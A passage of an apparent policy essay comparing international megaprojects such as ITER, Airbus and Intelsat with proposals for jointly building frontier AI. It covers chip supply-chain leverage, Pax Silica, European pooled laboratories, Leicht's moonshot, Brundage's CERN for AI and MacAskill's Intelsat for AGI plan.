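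Assembly has since gone well. The sixth module went in almost six months early (World Nuclear News, *In pictures*, 2026). In October, World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026) reported that Europe had delivered its last sector. The seventh module went in on 25–26 November with less than five centimetres of clearance on each side, and the last two are due by mid-2027 (Voltgrid News, *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift*, 2026). Twelve robots must then weld the ring together without distorting it, which Hochwarth's *Der 1400-t-Hub war nur der Anfang* (2026) calls ITER's largest welding task.

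Russia remains a full member of ITER. The EU has shut it out of its main research programmes, but ITER's members can only leave, not expel one another (Andersen, 2026, *Därför fortsätter samarbetet mellan ryska och europeiska forskare*). Russia shipped a large magnet coil to France eight months into the war in Ukraine, and in June 2026 ITER signed a new cooperation agreement with the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow. Some members of the European Parliament want to know how the EU will end its reliance on Russian parts. *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (Euronews, 2026) calls this a dilemma for Brussels, since fusion has become a strategic priority.

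### Hard to leave, hard to expel

Partners stayed in these projects partly because they had much to lose and little to gain by leaving. ITER's treaty also barred members from withdrawing in the first ten years, and a member that withdraws later still owes its share of construction costs. Leaving was easy before there was a treaty and before anyone had made parts. The United States dropped out of ITER's design phase in the late 1990s and came back in 2003.

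The same ties make it hard to remove a member the others no longer want. Europe can't remove Russia from ITER, and NASA can't remove it from the Space Station. This could be the more serious problem for an AI project, because a hostile member might learn how to build a weapon rather than an experimental power source like ITER's.

The main drawback of dividing the work is delay, because a machine that needs every part can't be finished until the last one arrives. If seven members each have an 80 per cent chance of delivering on time, and their delays are independent, the chance that all seven will be on time is 0.8⁷, or about 21 per cent. A second supplier for each part improves the odds but costs more. When work is allotted for political reasons, it is also awkward to move a contract from a failing member to one that is delivering.

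### Which parts of an AI project have a wing joint?

Electricity is the easiest AI component to specify. A data centre needs a certain voltage and number of megawatts, and the model works the same whichever country generates the power. Chips are nearly as easy to specify, but engineers tune their training programs to one maker's chips and may need months to switch to another's.

Handing data from one country to another can go wrong, even though the data is only files. Models do not read text directly. A program called a tokeniser first turns it into numbers, each standing for a word or part of a word. If one country prepares the data with its own tokeniser and a second country's model uses another, the number that means "river" in one may mean "tax" in the other, and the model will train on nonsense. Somebody would notice that quickly. Subtler flaws, such as test questions mixed into the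 training text, may not show until the training run is over, just as the leaks appeared only after the corroded pipes had reached France.

Algorithms are more like the A380's wiring, because the parts of the work depend on each other. A change to the model's structure can affect how fast it should learn, how engineers spread it over the chips and how much data it needs. Two national teams could divide this work only if they shared their code and talked constantly, and then each would know nearly everything the other knew.

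The finished model has a clean interface, since one country can send the file to another, but the recipient then no longer needs the sender. A clean interface makes work easier to divide, but the Space Station's partners depend on one another through complicated connections that need constant supply. Electrical power is the exception, because it is easy to specify and the supplier can usually still cut it off.

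AI also advances much faster than airliners or reactors. Belfield gives the compute used to train GPT-2 as 2 × 10²¹ FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and GPT-4 as 2 × 10²⁵. OpenAI released them about four years apart, so training compute grew roughly tenfold a year. A project that fixed its plans at the start and then lost two years, as the A380 did, would train its model with a hundredth of the compute used for its newest rivals. Belfield thought another 10,000-fold rise was possible by 2030, or about 3.7-fold a year. At that slower rate, a two-year delay would still leave the project with about a fourteenth of its rivals' compute. It could order more chips to catch up, but each member would have to agree to pay for them.

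Approving a change of plan might alone take too long. ITER's director-general submitted the new schedule to the members in June 2024, and they endorsed the overall approach in November. Five months is a short time for a reactor project, but Belfield says the most capable AI models take months to train, and companies train them only once or twice a year. An AI project that took five months to approve each change of plan could miss a generation of models.

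Countries could divide the buildings, power lines and chip orders without adding much delay, because these take years anyway. The research would probably have to stay with one closely connected team, and the country hosting that team would be in the best position to keep the model.

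## The AI chip supply chain, already divided among allies

Several allied countries already build the hardware for advanced AI together, although no treaty assigned their roles. A chip designed in California needs Dutch machines, German mirrors, Japanese chemicals, Korean memory and a Taiwanese factory. Each of these countries could delay the next generation of chips, but none has much power over chips already delivered.

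### One chip, six countries

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips. Its engineers lay out the circuits with specialised software, mainly from other American firms, and send the design files to TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips for others.

TSMC starts with a polished disc of silicon, often made in Japan. A machine from Tokyo Electron coats the disc with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical made mostly by Japanese firms. The disc then goes into a lithography machine, which prints the circuit pattern with light. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. Inside ASML's machine, a laser from the German firm Trumpf hits droplets of tin to produce the light, and mirrors from Zeiss, also German, direct it onto the silicon. Other machines, many of them American, etch the pattern and add material. The factory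 repeats this cycle for dozens of layers, which takes months.

The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of it. TSMC mounts the processor and memory together, usually in Taiwan.

| Country | Part | Rough share in 2025 | Possible replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
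| United States | AI chip design | Well over half (Nvidia alone) | Google and Amazon design their own, as does Huawei in China |
| Netherlands | EUV lithography machines | 100% | None on the market |
| Germany | Mirrors for EUV machines | 100% | None on the market |
| Japan | Advanced photoresist, coating machines | About 90% | A few suppliers elsewhere, but factories need long trials before switching |
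| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | About 80% | Micron, an American firm, makes most of the rest |
| Taiwan | Manufacture of the most advanced chips | About 90% | Samsung, Intel and TSMC's own plants in Arizona |

Korea has less leverage than Germany, even though its memory earns far more money, because buyers can get some memory from Micron, while only Zeiss makes the mirrors for EUV machines. But Zeiss sells those mirrors only to ASML, so Germany could not withhold them without hurting its own firm. ASML makes the light sources for its machines in San Diego, where the American government could block their shipment. Belfield writes that the supply chain took decades and trillions of dollars to build. He doesn't expect it to become less concentrated soon, because several near-monopolies have kept high margins despite rivals' attempts to break in.

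### How a country can use its part

The simplest method is to refuse an export licence. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Belfield points out that the policy relies on Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. They cooperate partly because they share American worries about China and partly to keep close ties with the United States. Unlike its partners, the United States also claims control over some foreign goods made with its technology, so it can forbid a Taiwanese factory from shipping certain chips to a third country.

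A government could also stop its companies from servicing machines they have already sold. Lithography machines need spare parts and regular maintenance by ASML's technicians, so a factory cut off from both would lose output over months. Less conspicuously, the Korean government could press SK Hynix and Samsung to supply Korean data centres first when memory is scarce. Other countries would find it hard to call this hostile, because some customers have to wait in any shortage.

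All of these methods cut off the supply of future chips but leave installed ones running. How much this harms a country depends on how fast everybody else is growing. The research group Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If a country owned the largest site when its suppliers cut it off, and the trend continued, its site would be half the size of the new record holder after seven months and about a tenth after two years. Belfield makes the same point in saying that the best chips are hard to stockpile.

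Cutting off a service takes effect at once, as America's allies found in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the American developer Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Tom Tugendhat, a British member of parliament, complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access in the middle of vital research. A European Commission spokesman said such measures should not discriminate against partners. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported both reactions and said the order had also locked out many of Anthropic's own employees. About two weeks later the government relaxed the controls and Anthropic restored global access to Fable (Fortune, 2026). Britain's imported chips kept working throughout, but they could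 not replace a model that Britain did not hold.

A chip supplier could gain similar power over hardware it has already delivered. Under what Belfield calls remote enforcement, a small processor on each chip would need a regularly renewed digital certificate, and the chip would slow down or stop without one. Whoever issued the certificates could then slow or shut down every other member's data centres. After June 2026, allies might reasonably hesitate to buy such chips from the United States.

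### Pax Silica

The United States has been trying to organise these suppliers into an alliance called Pax Silica. It began in December 2025 with a declaration on "mutual prosperity, technological progress, and economic security" (NE Global, *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*). Explaining its purpose in remarks published by the Hudson Institute, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state in charge, said that America's opponents were using other countries' dependency "as a leash". He also wanted American-led systems to become the global default, which would make the allies dependent on those systems.

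Pax Silica grew quickly. The EU joined on 25 June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). By then the alliance's members included Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Germany, Britain and India, as well as Argentina and Kazakhstan, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). At the summit where the EU joined, 35 countries signed a looser declaration on AI opportunity. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 member countries plus the EU and Taiwan. He reports that critics find the group unfocused and too centred on the United States, and object that it is not binding and excludes Canada and Mexico.

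In November the Trump administration tried to turn the alliance into a wider economic security pact. EU countries complained of vague definitions and feared for their freedom to make their own rules, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). They also disliked the administration's wording on "superintelligence".

Ten countries signed the resulting San Francisco Declaration on 15 November: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. They agreed to treat safeguarding supply chains as a shared endeavour, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). They also proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs and technology security.

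The declaration covers areas ranging from raw materials and technical knowledge to ports, power systems and digital platforms. But the signers did not agree on a common list of controlled goods or binding limits on exports to China, as the Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) points out. In March the State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of it Congress had appropriated or the department had spent.

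The Netherlands, Germany and Taiwan, which make the lithography machines, the mirrors and most of the chips, were not among the ten that signed the new pact on its first day. 凤凰网 reported that the Financial Times expected the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission to sign later that week. Ten days after the signing, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) still referred to the United States and nine partners, and accused them of blockading the AI supply chain. Even if the Europeans sign, each government will still decide for itself what its companies may ship.

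### Belfield's chips agreement and allied partnership

Belfield's plan would require much more of its members. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, they would export large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries that an International AI Agency had found to be following its safeguards. The agreement is modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which places restrictions on nuclear exports to countries that have not satisfied international inspectors. A country that lost access could regain it by complying. Members would start with a registry of chips and withhold chips from outsiders only in the last of four phases.

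The agreement would cover less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. It would also need few participants, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the critical steps in the supply chain. But in such a small group, one country's refusal to cooperate could seriously damage the agreement. If the Netherlands kept selling EUV machines to a country the others had cut off, that country could eventually make its own advanced chips.

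Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling and home-grown chips. It could also look as unfair as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does to countries without nuclear weapons, and he expected large chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to resent it. The Emirates have since signed the San Francisco Declaration, but its terms are far less demanding than Belfield's, so their signature is weak evidence that they would accept his. He answers concerns about China by arguing that existing controls cut it off entirely, while his agreement would at least offer a way back in.

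Belfield's second proposal is a public-private partnership, led by the United States, that would train frontier models at heavily secured sites. The members would agree on a pilot project, increase their investment if it went well, and then bring in the remaining frontier projects. Belfield argues that this could be safer and more legitimate than leaving frontier training to large companies or to one state. He also expects that few companies could afford it alone, because the data centre for a 2030 training run might require hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment.

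Allies would mainly receive access to chips, for training models and for running them on a large scale. In exchange, they would presumably contribute what they already have. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would supply the machines, materials, memory and manufacturing, so part of what they received would be their own exports in finished form. Britain and Australia make none of the main parts in the table, so they would have to offer money, electricity, sites or researchers.

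The chips agreement would also make the partnership harder to leave. A country that left and stopped following the agency's safeguards would lose its supply of new chips, so its breakout time would depend on the chips it already had. The United States would be better placed than its allies if the secured sites were on its territory. The Dutch or Korean government could delay the next model by withholding chipmaking machines or memory, but neither could stop the Americans from running the current one. To protect themselves, the allies would need to host some of the data centres or hold a key that the model needs to run.

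### China as a test of breakout time

China provides the best evidence of how long a country takes to replace chips it can't buy. Four years after American export controls began, China's leading chip designer, Huawei, runs a large AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia on its own Ascend chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site cost $6.4 billion and has the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s, which are Nvidia chips from 2022. Epoch's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) puts that at about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

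Measuring the gap in years makes it easier to compare with earlier breakout times. According to Epoch AI's records, the largest American site had reached 80,000 H100-equivalents by August 2024, so Horinger was about two years and three months behind in November 2026. It may have reached that size some months earlier, which would shorten the lag a little. Epoch AI expects Horinger to grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, a level the Americans passed between September 2024 and February 2025, so it would then be at least three years behind. If the capacity of the largest site keeps doubling every seven months, Horinger will have less than 3 per cent of that capacity by then.

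Memory is currently Huawei's tightest constraint. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026, but expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese factories produce more. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory is due to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two ratios gives Nvidia roughly 200 times Huawei's total computing output in 2026 and still about 100 times in 2028. China is making good progress on memory, the Korean part of the chain, but its lack of Dutch EUV machines will then hold it back more. Without them, its factories have not moved beyond an older generation of manufacturing. Huawei hopes to get round this by stacking circuits vertically, but its first AI chip built that way is not due until 2030.

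China has done better at running models on its own chips than at training them. In December 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek said Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Huawei's chips did not need to match Nvidia's best for this, because they were only running a finished model. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* had reported earlier that DeepSeek still produced most of its output on Western hardware, and that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of its next model. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes part of the difficulty to buggy and poorly documented software, though Epoch thought Chinese firms could train on domestic chips at extra cost.

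A member that left a joint AI project with a copy of the weights could probably do the same, and would need new chips mainly to train a successor. Even then, it might not fall far behind. The House Homeland Security Committee says distillation has helped keep Chinese models near the frontier despite the shortage of chips. Denying China chips has kept its data centres small, but has done much less to keep its models behind. Few allies could copy China's effort, since it depends on a huge domestic market and a government willing to pay for inferior chips for years.

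China also controls materials that the allied supply chain needs, including most of the world's refined rare earths. SemiAnalysis reports that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had to resume selling Nvidia chips to China to restart shipments of such materials. Belfield had expected bipartisan support to keep the chip controls in place for the foreseeable future. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. A deal of that size would save China about two years of work on replacing American chips. It would also put the Dutch government in the awkward position of explaining to ASML why the company must keep turning down Chinese orders while Nvidia accepts them.

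## European and middle-power plans to pool an AI laboratory

Countries that supply parts for American AI or buy it could pool their money, chips and researchers in a laboratory of their own. Seven European governments launched a small one in December 2026, and published plans exist for much larger ones. These plans are fairly detailed about what members would contribute but vaguer about who would hold the finished model and what would stop a member from leaving with it.

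### The European Future AI Initiative

Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission in Paris on 2 December. Governments provide computing capacity on public machines and private investors provide money, according to the official announcement, Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). The private partners have committed €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027. The difference may be public money or a value assigned to the computing time.

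The laboratory will be open and non-profit, and will study new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written news summary, gives the laboratory's computing time as 100 million GPU-hours a year, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour. The laboratory's advisory committee includes Piotr Sankowski, the head of Poland's IDEAS research institute, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). An open laboratory would presumably publish its results, but that could mean papers alone or also the code and model weights. Members would need the weights to run the models themselves.

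100 million GPU-hours would keep about 11,400 chips running continuously for a year. Epoch AI's figures imply that Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, has the capacity of nearly 1.2 million H100s. If EFAI's chips are about as fast as H100s, it will have about 1 per cent of that capacity. Newer chips might raise the figure to 2 or 3 per cent.

That is still enough for serious experiments. An H100 working at 40 per cent of its peak speed does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so the yearly allowance comes to about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or seven times Belfield's figure for GPT-4. But if frontier training runs have grown 3.7-fold a year since GPT-4's release in 2023, the slower of Belfield's two rates, a single run in spring 2027 would use more than 25 times the laboratory's yearly allowance. EFAI could test a new architecture at moderate scale but could not train a frontier model by the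 usual methods.

EFAI appears to have grown out of an earlier plan by France, Germany and the Commission. In *Frontier AI initiative*, the think tank CFG called that plan the world's best-funded non-profit AI initiative and expected it to launch in the first quarter of 2026. If EFAI is the same project, work will start about 15 months late. At the rate Epoch AI has measured, the largest AI data centre grows more than fourfold in that time.

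### The Oxford blueprint

A much more ambitious plan came from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in November 2025. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, by Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries that have AI talent, data and computing but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. It leaves the membership open. The Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio is one of its 29 authors.

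Members would contribute compute, people and data. The compute would come from public supercomputers such as Germany's Jupiter, which has 24,000 chips, and from the large data centres that the EU calls gigafactories. Members would also jointly pay experts to label training data, which American companies buy privately. However, members would start with much less compute than the United States. In Epoch AI's data for October 2025, the other G7 countries had the equivalent of 79,000 H100s, and the United States had 1,079,000.

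The case for talent rests on the fact that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. This is limited evidence, because the 87 include people such as a French researcher who has spent twenty years in California, and citation counts favour people with long academic careers over the engineers who run large training jobs. Still, it shows that many leading researchers have a home country outside the two leading powers, which might help with recruitment if the pay and the chips were good enough.

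Abecassis and colleagues give no total budget, but they project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that a leading cluster of chips will cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. A laboratory needs several of each to keep up. The projection for clusters already looks too low. It puts the leading cluster of 2026 at $5.7 billion, which is less than Epoch AI thinks Huawei spent on its far smaller site at Horinger. Huawei's chips deliver less computing power per dollar, but the difference is too small to explain the gap.

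The partnership would have a few core sites, fewer than it had members, because good researchers need to work near one another. Member states would oversee appointed leaders, who would be free to make daily decisions. Countries could contribute money or in-kind resources, and their licensing rights might depend on how much they gave. The founders would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally for everyone or release them openly.

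To limit American pressure, the blueprint would have members avoid foreign-owned data centres as far as possible. It doesn't explain where the chips would come from if the United States stopped selling them. According to a note, the whole plan assumes continued access to hardware sold largely by American companies, and reducing this dependence would also require investing in chipmaking. Abecassis and colleagues hope instead that the laboratory could need fewer chips than the leaders, as DeepSeek and the French company Mistral did, by choosing its research carefully.

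### Leicht's moonshot

Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment doubts that careful choices will be enough. He wrote his proposal in June 2026, just after the American export order on Anthropic's models. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, argues that if frontier AI is decisive and American supply is unreliable, other countries need a frontier laboratory of their own, built by the one method known to work. He puts the cost at roughly $500 billion over four years:

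| Item | Cost in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| About 3 million chips, in secure data centres | 275–300 |
| Energy subsidies, payments to host regions and other measures to keep voters on side | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying about half of the members' existing AI industry | 25 |
| Renting chips and taking over public supercomputers until the new sites open | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
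| Access to foreign AI agents for the first 18 months | 3 |

The items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. Leicht presents them as order-of-magnitude guesses, and some are loose. For instance, he allows $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but at the $5–8 million a year he suggests for each, they would cost at most $4.8 billion over four years. Errors of that size hardly affect the total, because more than half of it goes on chips and buildings.

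His first members would be the EU, Canada and Australia. He would like Britain, Japan and South Korea to join too, but thinks they depend too much on American protection to be reliable at first. Australia, Scandinavia, Spain and Portugal could power data centres with renewables, and France and Finland could use nuclear plants. Other countries could buy access without getting a full vote.

The project would work like a private company, led by about seven founders with proven research judgement. Each government would appoint a senior official, whom Leicht calls a project czar, to deal with the company and keep politics away from the engineers. Governments would carry the early risk and own the resulting business, as he thinks they did with Airbus. Spreading offices and data centres across several countries would make the project less vulnerable to any one of them.

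Leicht has the most developed answer to American pressure, a "coercion shield". If Washington blocked chip sales to the project, the coalition would withhold EUV machines, raw materials and, if South Korea had joined, memory chips. Nvidia would then have a strong reason to lobby the US government to let the sales continue.

The timing favours the United States. An American embargo would hurt the project at once, while it was still buying most of its chips. Withholding EUV machines and their servicing would take months to have much effect, and ASML would lose its main customers. Several possible members have also promised to cooperate with Washington on supply chains through Pax Silica. The threat to withhold the machines might still work if the Americans thought the project was too weak to be worth a fight, which Leicht is counting on, but it would become less reliable as the project began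 to succeed.

Leicht does not expect any of this to happen. He offers the plan partly as a serious proposal for governments with enough willpower and partly to show why sovereign frontier AI is unlikely.

### A CERN for AI

At CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, many countries jointly pay for and manage very expensive instruments. Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, would apply this model to frontier AI. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, written around the change of American administration in late 2024, he proposed a civilian project that would gradually become the world's leading AI developer.

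Unlike the other plans, his would start with the United States, which he would like to lead the project. Its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) would join early to help with security. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands would also join early because the chip supply chain depends on them. The project would have some partnership with the EU, and China would have to join before long. American leadership would remove American pressure from outside the project, but the partners would depend on American decisions inside it.

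Brundage gives no cost. Companies would contribute compute, engineers and research secrets, and governments would contribute money, power and protection. The work would go in this order:

1. Build data centres secure enough to keep the weights from the most capable thieves.
2. Pool safety research, and agree on how much risk to accept.
3. Combine compute and methods to train AI well beyond human ability.
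4. Distribute the benefits, often through weaker versions of the model.

In practice the steps would overlap. Brundage wants security first because a project that pooled everyone's best methods would otherwise be an attractive target for theft.

He also suggests that companies start with small pledges of compute. One might commit 1 per cent of its compute, a second might match it, and the first might then go to 3 per cent. Pledges could be made conditional on enough others signing. Members could move gradually with compute because they can withdraw their chips. When they began sharing algorithms in the third step, they would face the same problem as the negotiators of 1946, who could not take back information once it was disclosed.

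Brundage would separate the place where the AI runs from the power to decide how to use it. Important decisions would need consent from a wide range of members, and randomly chosen people might make some of them. He worries that a country with its own secret project could use its votes to slow the joint project while its own caught up. He does not settle what to do about military uses, and he accepts that the plan might fail as the Baruch Plan did.

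### Could a member leave with the model?

If EFAI publishes its weights, a member that leaves can keep using them, as can anyone outside the project. The departing member's breakout time would be the time it needed to find enough chips. European governments may prefer this after June 2026, because nobody can revoke a model that is already on their own machines. The only things left to control would be the computing time, the staff and whatever the staff had learned but not yet written up. A government that withdrew its supercomputer would slow the others down but could not stop them.

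Leicht argues that if there is a better architecture to find, an American developer with far more compute will probably find it first. If EFAI did get there first and published, that developer could scale up the idea before EFAI, which has so few chips, was able to. European companies could use it as well, but they would have no head start. Keeping the results secret for a while would give them one, but it would reduce the openness that might attract researchers.

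The Oxford blueprint could lead to very different outcomes, depending on how the founders chose to share the model. If members received the weights under licence, a country that left would have to delete its copy, but the others could not check that it had. If a central body ran the model for everybody, the country with the data centre could keep the model, and the others would own a share of something they could not access, much as Iran did with Eurodif.

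Abecassis and colleagues also mention federated learning, which the French supercomputing agency GENCI and the University of Bristol have worked on together. Each centre trains a copy of the model on its own data and shares only the changes to the model, which the partners combine. This lets each country keep control of its data and machines, but in the ordinary version every centre ends up with the model's full weights.

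Leicht's plan relies on money to hold the coalition together. Members would commit most of their resources in advance and could not withdraw their stake early. A country that had paid a tenth of the bill would lose $50 billion by leaving. It might still take the model with it, since some governments would want secure data centres at home for national security work, and those would need copies of the model. Leicht thinks a new frontier model helps for about three months before its owner needs a newer one, so losing access to later models could deter a country more than losing its stake. That deterrent would be weak if the United States offered the defector access to better models.

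No single host could easily stop Leicht's project. If five countries each held a fifth of the 3 million chips and one left, the other four would still have 2.4 million. Losing the Netherlands would do more damage, because without its machines the coalition would have little to threaten the United States with.

Brundage comes closest to protecting the model's weights. He wants the world to be confident that nobody can remove them without a visible series of decisions involving many people. He would also test dividing research secrets among teams, so that one leaker or departing member could take only some of them. Groves divided secrets in a similar way in the Manhattan Project, but Brundage recognises that too much division could make it impossible for outsiders to trust the AI project. These measures would make it hard for a junior partner to steal the model, but would do less to restrain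 the government whose police guard the data centre. None of the four designs gives each member a component that the finished model needs to run.

### Can Europe build one?

European countries have shown that they can share the cost of a supercomputer. Six countries and EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, are funding LUMI-AI, a €388 million supercomputer planned for Finland (Stanciuc, 2026, *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*). The French state-owned company Bull will build it with European cooling and networking, but the chips come from the American firm AMD.

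The gigafactories would be much larger. The EU is offering €10 billion towards seven of them, each with at least 100,000 advanced chips, and hopes to attract another €20 billion from private investors (McNeil 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, found that only about €1 billion of the €30 billion was committed. Even if all seven opened at the minimum size, they would have 700,000 chips in total, less than a quarter of what Leicht thinks a frontier project needs. The Oxford blueprint forecast that the first five would open by 2027, which now looks very unlikely because bidding opened only in July 2026.

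Another handicap is the price of electricity, which can be two or three times as high in the EU as in the United States or China, according to a Commission report that McNeil cites. Leicht points out in Europe's favour that Germany built terminals for liquefied gas within ten months during the 2022 energy crisis. But that was one government acting in an emergency, and a coalition would first have to agree on where to build.

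EFAI may find it harder to fund salaries than to obtain computing time. Its private funding is €160 million a year, or about $180 million. At the pay Leicht suggests for senior researchers, that would cover between 23 and 36 of them and no other staff. If EFAI paid less, it could still attract people who care about open science or want to live in Europe, but it would struggle to recruit engineers who have trained frontier models, whose experience it most lacks.

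Europe's existing AI companies further complicate these plans. Mistral runs one of the EU's largest AI data centres but has not kept pace with the American leaders or with DeepSeek, according to McNeil. Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators Summit* (2026) reports that Mistral joined Airbus, BMW and others at the summit in a separate pledge to speed up European AI. A pooled laboratory could coexist with such companies and supply them with ideas if it did basic research, but it would compete with them for chips, staff and government contracts if it sold frontier models. Leicht would buy the useful companies and break up their structures, though the French government might object if Mistral were one of them.

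Abecassis and colleagues also disagree with Leicht about whether a smaller project is worth having. They argue that even a partnership that missed the frontier would leave its members with better researchers, data and infrastructure. Leicht thinks such a project is pointless as a route to sovereignty, because countries should buy the best American models if they remain available, and a model some months behind is no substitute if they don't. The two positions are closer than they sound, since Abecassis and colleagues also conclude that only frontier-level ability would make members less vulnerable.

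Neither argument covers short interruptions, such as the two-week loss of Fable in June 2026. A somewhat weaker model running on European machines could have kept many of the affected hospitals and companies working, and that would not have required a joint laboratory. Abecassis and colleagues note that some downloadable models were about three months behind in certain abilities, so a government worried about the next interruption could store one now and reserve enough chips to run it.

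## The Intelsat for AGI proposal

In January 2026 the philosopher Will MacAskill, of the research organisation Forethought, published a plan he calls "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Nine countries would found a joint AGI project under American leadership, and each would hold part of the encrypted weights. The plan goes further in dividing the finished model than the European and middle-power plans do.

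### How Intelsat worked

The United States could have built a satellite network alone in the early 1960s. It led the world in communications satellites, and its allies had no rockets that could launch them. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), MacAskill and Rose Hadshar explain why it chose an international project instead. The Soviet Union had put the first satellite and the first man into orbit, and President Kennedy wanted a quick success in space that would also win over developing countries. The likely alternative was a private network owned by the telephone company AT&T, which would have served mainly rich countries.

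In 1962 Congress set up a private company, COMSAT, to create the satellite network with other nations. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed the interim agreements that founded Intelsat. Members put in capital and paid for their use of the system. In return they received satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the technical information. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites. The first satellite was launched in April 1965, and by 1969 the network reached every continent, in time to broadcast the Moon landing.

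Votes depended on expected use, which the negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. This gave the United States about 60 per cent, partly because long-distance domestic calls to places such as Hawaii counted. New members would dilute the American share, but never below 50.5 per cent. On fourteen important subjects the United States needed another 12.5 per cent of the votes, which it could get only with some European support. For several of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together held 8.5 per cent, so if all three sided with the Americans, the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

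The allies accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, and the interim agreements obliged the United States to convene new talks, which began in 1969. The permanent agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 per cent, took the management away from COMSAT over the following six years and made it easier for members to set up regional systems. Intelsat then lost business to national satellites in the 1970s, to regional systems such as Eutelsat and Arabsat in the 1980s, and to fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Its members privatised it in 2001.

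Intelsat divided costs, votes and profits, but it did little to divide custody. Each country controlled the ground stations on its own soil, so it could cut itself off but could not stop the satellites. The United States kept control of the rockets, and it agreed to launch Symphonie, a communications satellite built by France and West Germany, only if they did not use it commercially. Europe responded with the Ariane rocket, which first flew in 1979, fifteen years after the interim agreements. Europe probably needed less time than that to develop its own launcher, since Intelsat was meeting most of its needs in the meantime.

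### The plan for AGI

MacAskill sets out his version of the proposal in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a draft treaty in plain English. He counts AI as AGI only if it works more cheaply than people at any level of expertise.

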